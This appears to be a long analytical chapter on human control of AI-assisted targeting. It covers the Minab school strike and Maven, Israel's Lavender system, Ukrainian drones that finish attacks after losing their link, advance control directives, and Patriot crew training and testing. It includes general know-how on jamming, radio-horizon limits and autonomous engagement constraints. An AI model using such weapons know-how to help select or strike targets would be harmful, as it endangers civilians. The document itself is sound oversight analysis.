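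There were still several chances to catch the error. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, leaving fewer than 20 people, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site. The rules didn't require a specialist's review, but someone whose job is to check who uses a building would have had a good chance of identifying the school, since it had a website.

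Three sources told CNN that people had repeatedly warned that outdated intelligence needed to be re-verified, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that skipping this step contributed directly to the strike. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign.

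American and Israeli air strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time on 28 February. Amnesty International (2026) reports that, according to the provincial governor, the school was hit an hour later. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school compound. Satellite images described in NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggest that the attack on the school was part of a precision strike on the neighbouring military complex. Published death tolls range from just over 150 to about 175, and NDTV counts at least 123 children among the dead.

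The missiles seem to have worked as intended. They hit the building someone had chosen, so a more accurate weapon would have killed the same children.

### Who has established what

The public account of the strike rests on evidence of varying strength. There is good open evidence that an American missile hit a building that had looked like a school for years. Anyone can check the satellite images, and weapons analysts who examined fragments from the site identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which Iran is not known to have.

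Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from anonymous officials. The reports of a compressed schedule, a missing civilian-harm review and reliance on Maven come from more than two dozen current and former US officials who spoke to Bloomberg. That many people are unlikely to have invented the same story, but some may have wanted to protect their own office, and any who opposed the staff cuts had a reason to emphasise them. The officials described a series of preventable lapses with no single decisive error, whereas some headlines blame AI.

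Even insiders seem to have understood little at first. A person familiar with the strike said earlier that there was "some confusion on why it was on the target list", according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Israeli officials told the Post that nobody had cross-checked this target with Israel's forces.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the US carried out the strike and committed a war crime. The mission held that the US had aimed at the school building itself while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

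The mission worked without American cooperation. In a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), it acknowledges that the US neither answered its requests for information nor fully disclosed the American inquiry. The mission's explanation for the error is also partly second-hand. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, it noted that credible civil society organisations thought verification failures, including outdated intelligence, were the most likely explanation. The report therefore shows more about what happened to the building than in the headquarters. Lawyers disagree about whether the mission's reasoning supports a finding of a war crime. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks it could have made a more convincing case.

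The Straits Times reports that the mission also described intelligence that the anonymous officials apparently did not mention. The US relied on this intelligence, which suggested that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This and the stale classification could both be true, if an old record marked the building as military and a newer report placed a commander in it. But the lesson would change, because checking whether a man is in a building is much harder than checking whether the building is a school.

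South China Morning Post's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings from the Pentagon's own inquiry. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that it had been effectively complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesperson said it was still going on. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth what part AI, including Maven, played in choosing the school, and the Pentagon cited the inquiry as its reason for not answering publicly. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly dismissed the UN report, saying that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

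Testing the arithmetic above would require unpublished facts, including how many people approved the target, how long each spent on it, what Maven displayed, and whether anyone opened a recent image.

### How much the software contributed

In March, anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike on the school and that human error was more probable, according to Gizmodo. They said the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the information to Central Command. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officers and people familiar with the campaign.

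The September reports contradict this less than they seem to, because they still trace the false classification to people and old databases. They add that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

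Palantir has an interest in saying so, but its statement is consistent with the officials' account. The software ranked a site based on the record it had been given. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

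A misunderstanding like this is dangerous even when the software does everything its makers promised. Staff who believed that Maven checked for stale data had a reason to check less carefully themselves, and they would have taken the lack of a warning as a good sign. This resembles automation bias, except that in the usual experiments the machine misses something it was meant to detect, while Maven, if the officials are right, was never meant to detect stale data at Minab. A contract could have stated what Maven did not check, and the screen could have shown the date when someone last verified each classification.

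The school might have been hit even without Maven, because planners working by hand from the same database would have found the same false entry. American forces have made comparable mistakes when working more slowly. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two of them in Afghanistan, the 2015 attack on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians.

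However, a slower staff would probably have struck fewer places on the first day. If it could have prepared only the 100 most important targets, they might not have included a minor building in a provincial naval compound. Maven's ranking of the targets would settle this, but nobody has published it. So the software may have contributed to the deaths without making an error, by making it practical to attack places that a slower staff would never have reached.

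Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven in its early years, put the responsibility on the command, telling the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that in 2017 he could barely find people for the posts. The shortage of skilled reviewers therefore predates the software, although the software makes the shortage easier for a force to tolerate.

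### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel faced similar accusations two years earlier. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in a day. Journalists identified the system as Habsora, or the Gospel, which recommended buildings as targets.

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a second system, Lavender, which scored people on how likely they were to be members of armed groups. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one before approving a bombing. They said the main purpose of that check was to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from an internal sample that around 10% of the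 people marked were not militants.

If those figures are right and the 10% applies to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there. Checking that a target is male would remove any women the software had marked, but not a policeman or a man who had the same name as a fighter.

The army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it meets the conditions set by international law and the army's own rules. The two accounts conflict on what the system does and how officers used it. Records of how long officers had each file open could settle the second point, but the army has not released any.

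In the experiments described earlier, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on information from the software than on information from a human officer. This counts against the idea that Israeli officers generally trust machines too much. But it is weak evidence about officers who have a long queue of names and an instruction to clear it.

Even with 37,000 names to check, reviewers could have spent more than 20 seconds on each. The 20 reviewers assumed above could have given every name two 14-minute reviews in about 37 days. At 20 seconds a name, one person could approve the whole list once in about 206 hours, or five ordinary working weeks. If the officers' account is accurate, their superiors had decided that a short check was good enough, and faster software only made that decision easier to carry out.

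The two cases call for different remedies. A correct description of the Minab site already existed, so a better link between databases could have prevented the strike. Lavender, as the officers described it, inferred membership of an armed group from patterns of behaviour. Often no document would have shown whether the inference was right, so an officer with two hours might have done only a little better than one with two minutes. For targets like that, raising the score required for an attack, or requiring a separate source, would help more than lengthening the review.

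### Can the same software check the list?

Critics of fast targeting say that it makes human approval meaningless. An approval is informative only if the reviewer is less likely to give it to an unsound target than to a sound one. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 95% of sound targets and 20% of unsound ones. That reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a target is sound by 4.75 (95 divided by 20). If a hurried reviewer approves 99% of sound targets and 98% of unsound ones, the approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.01, so the commander learns almost nothing from it.

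Careful review depends on more than time, though. The US military had years to correct the entry for Minab, but several reviews failed to do so. Someone searching for the school online might have found it in a few minutes. A reviewer told to look for signs of civilian use could have done better in 14 minutes than one who spent 144 minutes rereading the old record.

Software can do that search for every target and repeat it every night. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Current AI models can read a school's website in Persian and compare satellite images from different years to detect a new wall.

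Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that since the strike Palantir has built tools for Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, looking for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one unnamed person, and there are no figures for how many anomalies were real, how many were false alarms, or how many wrong targets the tools missed.

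As a rough illustration, suppose such a tool flags 50 targets on a list of 1,000, including 4 of the 5 that are wrong. The 20 reviewers could spend three hours on each of the two reviews for every flagged target. That would use 18,000 of their 28,800 minutes and leave just under six minutes for each review of the other targets. Four of the five errors would then get a thorough check, even at the pace of the first day in Iran.

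The reviewer would be less likely to catch the fifth error than before, because they would have six minutes instead of 14 and would know that the software had found nothing wrong. Some staff at Central Command reportedly treated Maven this way before it had any such tools. As with confidence scores, a force would also need to give long reviews to a random sample of the unflagged targets.

The tools also need sources that do not share the database's mistakes. Software that checked only the main target database would have found a consistent record of an IRGC facility at Minab. To find the mistake, it would have needed the analyst's note from 2019, a recent image or the open internet. But an enemy who knew that American software consulted public maps could label a missile depot as a clinic. That is a good reason to have a person review flags instead of letting them cancel strikes automatically,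 although each false label would then take up some of the reviewers' time.

Faster software can make strikes safer or more dangerous, depending largely on how commanders use the time it saves. If Maven cuts the preparation of a list from hours to minutes, the staff can spend those hours vetting the targets, or they can add more targets and attack sooner. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from acting quickly under attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. One more day before the first strike would have given the 20 reviewers 29 minutes for each review instead of 14. Delaying the whole list might have made the attack less of a surprise, which is a fair concern, but a commander could have held back only the buildings that nobody had looked at recently and struck the rest on time.

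Someone must also have the authority to act on a warning. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 was right, but the warning stayed in the wrong system for seven years.

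## Setting limits in advance when the operator's link is cut

Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their aircraft seconds before impact, and some drones can now fly much of their route alone. Once the link is lost, nobody can act on a warning about the target, and the only human control left is what people decided beforehand.

### How the link breaks

A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies a drone uses, which drowns out the pilot's commands, the video or the satellite navigation signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes two Russian methods: portable jammers that protect a valuable object within 200 to 300 metres, and larger jammers with their own generators that cover much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces says Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones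 too.

Distance and terrain can break the link without any help from the enemy. On flat ground, two antennas can reach each other up to a distance in kilometres of roughly

4.12 × (√h1 + √h2)

where h1 and h2 are their heights in metres. A pilot with a 10-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from 54 kilometres away, but only from 22 kilometres once it has dropped to 5 metres. In an attack on something 30 kilometres away, the drone would fall below the radio horizon at a height of about 17 metres, in the last moments of its dive. Behind a hill it would happen much sooner.

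A second drone can relay the signal, but the link then depends on that drone. LB.ua (2026) reports that two Russian V2U attack drones crashed after Ukrainian fire brought down the reconnaissance drone relaying their signal. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U as able to choose its own targets, so these two either lacked that ability or weren't using it. Satellite links aren't limited by the horizon, but El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* explains that steep dives can turn a drone's Starlink antenna away from the satellites.

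Some units steer a drone through a thin optical cable that unwinds behind it, rather than by radio. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian drones of this kind fly 10 to 25 kilometres, with a few reports of 65. The cable makes them heavier and slower, but nobody can jam it. Within the cable's range, then, jamming alone is a weak argument for letting a drone finish an attack without an operator.

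Even a working link may be too slow. CSIS's interviewees described delays of two to three seconds, enough time for a truck travelling at 60 km/h to move 33 to 50 metres.

### What the weapon can do next

A drone that loses contact with its pilot can fly home, which is the safest choice for civilians. But its route may show the enemy where the pilot is, and many attack drones are not built to land. It can circle and wait for the signal to return, though this uses up its battery and makes it easy to shoot down. It can hold its course in case that takes it out of the jammed area, or continue to a target the pilot has already picked. It can also search for a target without the pilot's input.

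The last two choices may look the same from the ground, because in both a drone with no pilot dives at something and explodes. The difference is whether a person looked at that particular object and decided to destroy it, or only described a kind of object and a place to look.

### The last stretch of an attack

VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian add-on, lets an ordinary piloted drone finish an attack alone. CSIS describes how it works. The pilot enters a PIN to unlock the targeting functions, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use them, and flies towards the front while watching live video and the signal quality. If jamming begins, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through the jamming. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The drone then steers itself, though the pilot can still nudge it towards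 thinner armour if the link survives.

Before locking on, the pilot decides that the object is military, that it is worth attacking and that it should be attacked now. The software then steers and determines, in each frame, which part of the image is still the target.

The second of those tasks can go wrong. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, basic systems track only contrast in the image, while more advanced ones can distinguish types of object. If smoke hides a tank and a tractor emerges from it, a contrast tracker might follow the tractor.

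These periods are short. At 100 km/h, a drone crosses a 300-metre jammed zone in 11 seconds, and one that locks onto a target from a kilometre away reaches it in 36 seconds. Somebody can still step out of a doorway in that time. In Ukrainian practice, operators can override the automatic functions, but when the link is down they can't see the person or stop the drone.

### Why Ukrainian units want it

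Operators told CSIS that most missions with small piloted drones have a 10 to 15% success rate, while skilled pilots achieve 30 to 50%. Automatic guidance reportedly raises the rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but the midpoints of those ranges, 15% and 75%, imply a fivefold one. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in reporting high success rates. However, the figures are consistent with another CSIS finding, that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

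Better guidance may also protect bystanders. At a 15% success rate, a unit loses nearly six drones for every one that hits, compared with one for every three that hit at a 75% rate. Many of the lost drones carry explosives that come down somewhere unplanned.

Pilots are also hard to replace. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and frontline units have only 50 to 60% of the people they should have, according to The Cipher Brief. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day. Ukraine also hopes one person will be able to run several drones at once, as Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* reports. That would bring back the workload problem from the Tomahawk experiments.

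### How much autonomy is in use

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of automatic guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for those that strike further behind the front. The Hornet drone can fly more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) that by September 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of those strikes relied on AI guidance.

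In most of these attacks, a person still chooses the target. Kostiuk and colleagues found in February 2026 that people still make the decision to kill. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, has said much the same about choosing targets.

The Octopus interceptor is not the only exception. Ukraine says that when some drones lost their signal during Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, they followed a planned route and their warheads armed automatically on detecting a target. The Bumblebee, made by a company of former Google head Eric Schmidt, can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

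The most extreme case is a reported test near Chasiv Yar in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes ten drones that cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The only source is the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the government has not confirmed his claim. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets on their own. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which seems inconsistent with Octopus and with the defence ministry's publicity for a drone that guides itself to impact.

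Developers acknowledge that the technology has trouble with bad weather and camouflage, and that it struggles to track fast targets. It will usually hit a tank, but not necessarily the weak spot where a hit would destroy it. Fitting one company's kit to a new model of drone takes several weeks to a month. A specialist interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warned that an error during a 200-kilometre solo flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

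### Five limits that need no link

A commander who can't supervise a weapon can still restrict it before launch. A United Nations expert group has called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In practice, the commander has five limits to set.

| Limit | Example | What can defeat it |
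|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tanks only | Software that takes a tractor for a tank |
| Area | A square two kilometres across | A wrong position |
| Duration | Ten minutes of searching | Events within the ten minutes |
| Number of engagements | One attack | Several weapons that count separately |
| Conditions for aborting | A person within 50 metres | Anything the sensors miss |

Several of these limits depend on the same equipment that the enemy is trying to fool. An area limit works only if the drone's estimate of its position is accurate. If its navigation drifts by 1% of the distance flown, the drone will be two kilometres off after 200 kilometres, and could search entirely outside its square while its navigation still places it inside. The time limit is the most dependable, because it needs only a clock.

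Spiderweb's drones were tightly limited to large aircraft parked on military airfields, where few civilians would be and little else looks like a bomber. By contrast, the drones in the Chasiv Yar test were reportedly free to destroy anything in a given area (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". Such an order makes no exception for medics or surrendering soldiers.

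Tight limits do not help if they direct a weapon at the wrong target, as they did with the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that its operators sent it to a particular petrol station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which engineers had trained it to recognise. It hit a wall on its approach.

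### How risk grows as knowledge ages

Suppose an operator checks an area, sees no civilians and then loses the link. Harmless vehicles enter at a rate of r per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon mistakes a share q of them for targets. In an area of A square kilometres, t hours after the check, the expected number of wrong engagements is

r × q × A × t

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rqAt). This assumes that the vehicles stay and that the weapon sees them all and has enough ammunition. The table uses invented values of one vehicle per square kilometre every five hours (r = 0.2) and a 2% error rate.

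| Attack | Area | Time since the check | Chance of a wrong engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stretch to a locked target | 0.01 km² | 20 seconds | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Short search | 1 km² | 10 minutes | 1 in 1,500 |
| Long search | 25 km² | 2 hours | 18% |

The first row leaves out the chance that the pilot locked on to the wrong thing, which is surely far higher than 1 in 4.5 million. None of the rows includes bystanders near a correct target. But the three differ so much that the label "autonomous" is a poor guide to how dangerous each one is.

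A moving target makes the problem worse because the search area also has to grow. If the hypothetical drone swarm arrives 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted a tank formation, tanks moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they were seen, an area of 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, and the number of newcomers per square kilometre grows in proportion to the delay, so the risk grows with the cube of the delay. Cutting the delay from 20 minutes to 10 reduces the risk to an eighth. Roads and terrain would shrink the area in practice, but a commander pursuing a moving target should still usually tighten the time limit first.

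The same drone can therefore be much safer in one use than in another. A Hornet that keeps its satellite link until the final dive attacks using information a few seconds old. If it flew 200 kilometres without a link at 100 km/h, the information would be two hours old before the search began.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes putting such limits into an advance control directive, a document that a commander signs before deployment. It is modelled on the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide. A commander would likewise make the hard choices while there was still time to think.

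The commander would first work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down the simulation of a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speed up that of an undersea patrol that lasts for months, so that people could follow each decision. The directive would then state the terrain and weather it covers, the missions it allows, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for each function. Once out of contact, the weapon would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, act only within those scenarios, and provide a record when the link was restored.

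This would fix one of the problems that Christo's analyst had, because a person can think properly about a killing in three weeks but not in three minutes. Devitt also argues that a commander who signs on the basis of partial or misleading information isn't fully responsible for the result, which gives the staff a reason to disclose what the weapon does badly.

The main objection, which Devitt takes seriously, is that nobody can describe every situation in advance. Plenty of evidence shows that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation covers all the possibilities. Military plans have the same weakness. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Devitt answers that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to the few functions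 that people can plan for.

The medical comparison also makes the weapon look more acceptable than it is. A doctor can see that a directive doesn't fit the case and call the family, but a drone out of contact can't consult anyone. And the people under the drone haven't consented to the risk, as the patient has.

A directive might allow attacks on military trucks on one road, in daylight, for ten minutes. If villagers flee along that road in an abandoned army truck after the link fails, an attack on them could meet every condition in the directive and would still be wrong. The commander could add a rule to abort if civilians are visible, but that rule won't cover every case either.

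A broader rule would be to abort whenever the scene looks unfamiliar. This would reduce mistaken strikes but miss more real targets, which is acceptable when attacking a supply truck but not when an interceptor is defending a city. An enemy who learned of the rule would also put unusual objects on every truck to trigger an abort. Better onboard AI should recognise more of these scenes, including families in the back of a truck. But with the link cut, no onboard model can receive news of a ceasefire that began after take-off, so only a short time limit deals with that risk.

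Older weapons such as artillery shells can't detect that the scene has changed either, and some experts told Kramer that weapons should be required to carry AI so that they can check the scene before they strike. This argument is good when the alternative is a shell hitting the same spot at the same moment, but much weaker when the alternative is a drone on a cable with a pilot watching, or no attack at all.

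### Command in place of control

In a later chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the standard of meaningful human control. They think "control" assumes fairly simple machines that people manage in detail, and that the standard will hold armed forces back as machines do more on their own. Their alternative builds on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army that NATO has adopted as its overall philosophy of command. Under mission command, the commander explains the purpose, sets the acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to carry out the mission.

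Mission command is attractive here because it is meant to work when subordinates must act without further orders. But it relies heavily on their judgment. A lieutenant sent to hold a bridge who finds it already destroyed can see that the order no longer serves its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" when considering whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

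The part of this objection about understanding is getting weaker. A current large model could probably work out that a destroyed bridge doesn't need holding, although the small, cheap chips on most Ukrainian drones run much narrower software. The part about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. A drone can't face a court martial for using its initiative badly, as a lieutenant can, so its commander has to answer for decisions he neither made nor saw. If "command" means only a statement of purpose, it gives him less influence over those decisions than control did. He would also need something like Devitt's directive, with limits specific enough for someone to check afterwards whether the weapon kept to them.

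That check is difficult when there was no link. Small Wars Journal points out that such weapons may leave no operator's log or video, and a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its memory. Kramer reports that investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read which targets the drone was trained to attack because its Nvidia module was not encrypted. Ukraine encrypts its own targeting software to stop Russia from copying it, which would also prevent outside investigators from reading it. A force could address this by storing the limits, the software version and the last image the operator saw before the link failed somewhere other than on the drone.

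## Involving users in design, training and testing

A commander can limit a drone's search to ten minutes only if its makers built in a time limit, and can choose a sensible limit only if someone has tried the drone in realistic conditions. Much of an operator's control depends on choices that other people made years earlier. Operators can influence those choices by telling engineers what they need, trying prototypes, taking part in tests and reporting faults. The US Army has had a programme for this since 1985, but two decades of applying it to Patriot did not uncover the main problem.

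### Twenty years of MANPRINT

The Army set up MANPRINT, short for Manpower and Personnel Integration, so that engineers would design equipment around the soldiers who had to use it. It covers how many people a system needs, what skills they must have, how to train them, how to design the controls, and what risks the system poses to health and safety. Patriot had already entered service by then, so MANPRINT could affect only its upgrades.

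During a test of new Patriot software in 2006, the Army's manager for the system asked Hawley's team how 20 years of MANPRINT work could have missed the problems behind the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley reviewed the old assessments and test reports and found that assessors had kept checking controls and symbols and giving questionnaires to expert panels, even as the crew's job changed from operating the system to supervising it. Questionnaires reveal little about a new function, because operators who have never used it "don't know what they don't know". He also found no mention of Three Mile Island or the Vincennes, though specialists elsewhere were discussing both at length.

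Several of the problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier test results, but the MANPRINT staff didn't warn anyone about them. Others dismissed them as training issues that someone could fix later, and most were not fixed. The developers also knew that the software misclassified some aircraft. They assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether operators could.

The Army's rules made it convenient to label a problem a "training issue". If a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the programme manager has to submit a plan for fixing it before the Army will release the system, and an independent evaluator tracks the plan's progress. If a test reveals that crews can't do the job, the finding goes to the commands that run training, which don't have to reply. In 2006 the evaluator concluded that it had no authority to demand a plan from them. More warnings would probably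 have been ignored too, because nobody had to act on them.

Hawley belonged to the community he criticises, which makes his account more credible. But he worked mainly from documents, and he can't rule out that somebody noticed the problems and never wrote them down.

### Stating needs and trying prototypes

Users can save the most money and trouble at the start, when a mistaken idea exists only on paper. In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spent more than $3.5 billion on an air traffic control system that it never fully put to use. According to Hawley, controllers were reluctant to accept it, and tests suggested that it might not be reliable enough. If nobody consults users early, engineers can meet every specification in the contract and still give the crew a job they cannot do.

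Testing a prototype with users can reveal problems that a list of requirements misses. Both the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the Gettysburg's watch team saw a contact that didn't answer an IFF query, and neither knew that the equipment was faulty. A display could use one symbol for "no reply" and another for "this IFF may not be working". An engineer might think the second symbol unnecessary because the fault already appears on a maintenance screen. Watching a crew use the prototype in a simulated attack would show whether they look at that screen.

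Crews can also help to set the alarms. Suppose the IFF is faulty on one watch in 50, and an alarm catches 90% of the faults but also goes off on 10% of the watches when nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 watches it would give 18 real warnings and 98 false ones, and a sensible crew would soon ignore it. If the designers cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, about ten false warnings would remain, and nearly two warnings in three would be real. Designers working without users tend to judge each alarm separately, although the crew has to deal with all of them at once.

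Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, cite psychologist Gary Klein's warning that displays that filter information may hide the clues experienced operators rely on and keep new operators from learning them. A designer who wants a cleaner screen should therefore first find out what good operators look at. Asking them is not enough, because people often prefer the display they already know and may do better with another one.

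### What Boeing left out of the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet that entered service in 2017, had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. The company expected pilots to recognise any malfunction as a familiar problem with the trim, the tail setting that holds the nose up or down, and to correct it within seconds.

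On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots fought it without knowing what it was, and all 189 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the nose-down movement MCAS caused, but not how they reacted when the failed sensor also set off several other alarms, as happened on the Lion Air flight.

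The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew had never heard of MCAS either, but they switched off the electric trim motors, reportedly with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the crash, so the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019 had more information. They switched off the motors as instructed, but apparently couldn't move the trim by hand at the speed they were flying. They switched the motors back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. Telling pilots about MCAS had not been enough to prevent another crash. Before the aircraft model returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time both showed the nose too high, and the FAA required simulator training.

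### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, distinguish two kinds of expertise. Routine expertise is the ability to handle normal situations quickly and correctly. Adaptive expertise includes noticing that a situation isn't normal, abandoning the standard procedure and working out what to do. A Patriot crew with routine expertise can engage a missile that the computer has identified, but it needs adaptive expertise to wonder why the missile is arriving along the route that friendly jets use to return.

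They would teach the basics first, then give crews confusing scenarios with surprises. Instructors who have recently done the job themselves should explain immediately afterwards why each decision was right or wrong. The same people should train together and learn, as airline crews do, to question and back each other up, a habit the Gettysburg's watch team lacked.

An easy mistake would be to add the two accidents of 2003 to the syllabus, because crews would learn to recognise those accidents and treat them as one more drill. Even a good scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same people, who start to rely on their memory of it instead of working through the problem. Current language models could make it easier to write new scenarios, but an experienced instructor would still have to check them and take the crew through its mistakes.

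Crews also need to know where their software fails. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which people coped with imperfect automation if someone had warned them what kinds of errors to expect. They want developers to test a system until it fails, then tell crews where it failed. But they doubt that even well-prepared crews would always know when to trust the system.

The psychologist Donald Norman estimated that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become even a junior expert in a complex skill. Hawley and colleagues compared how long people trained for similar jobs in the mid-2000s.

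| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

Nine months at 40 hours a week comes to roughly 1,560 hours, less than a third of Norman's figure, and enlisted operators spent more than half of their initial course on maintenance. The comparison is limited because Norman's estimate is general and wasn't derived from missile crews, and the Israeli total includes ordinary work in a unit. Hawley and colleagues also don't report how American and Israeli crews would perform on the same scenarios, so we can't tell from the table how much the extra months improve safety.

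Longer training achieves less if the Army then moves people to other jobs. If soldiers take two years to become experts and stay for three, a third of the operators are experts at any time, compared with 60% if they stay for five. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley complained that the Army's personnel system made it hard to keep crews in place long enough. His team had demonstrated a course built around closely supervised practice, but air defence units bought the equipment and mostly did not adopt the teaching method. The Pentagon's test director, Michael Gilmore, had found that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

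### Testing with ordinary crews

In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use a system under realistic conditions. If the manufacturer's engineers or a hand-picked crew operate the system instead, the test measures how well it works for people who will not be using it in war. But if the ordinary soldiers are badly trained, nobody can tell whether they or the system caused a failure. Hawley uses GAO's term "hollow test" for a test that takes place as required but from which nobody learns anything about the system.

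When crews struggled in the 2006 Patriot test, the testers rewrote events to suit them. Hawley's team then came under enormous pressure to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes, and the request for release mostly left out the crews' difficulties. The Army's test procedures also classed soldiers' performance as a question of support, separate from the system's performance. That classification made little sense because the weapon's safety depended on somebody overruling it.

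Tests with crews are expensive, so they tend to be small. If 20 crews each face one false track and all 20 reject it, the testers can be 95% confident only that crews would accept a false track less than about 14% of the time. A test this small can expose a very unreliable arrangement, but it cannot show that the crew is a dependable safeguard.

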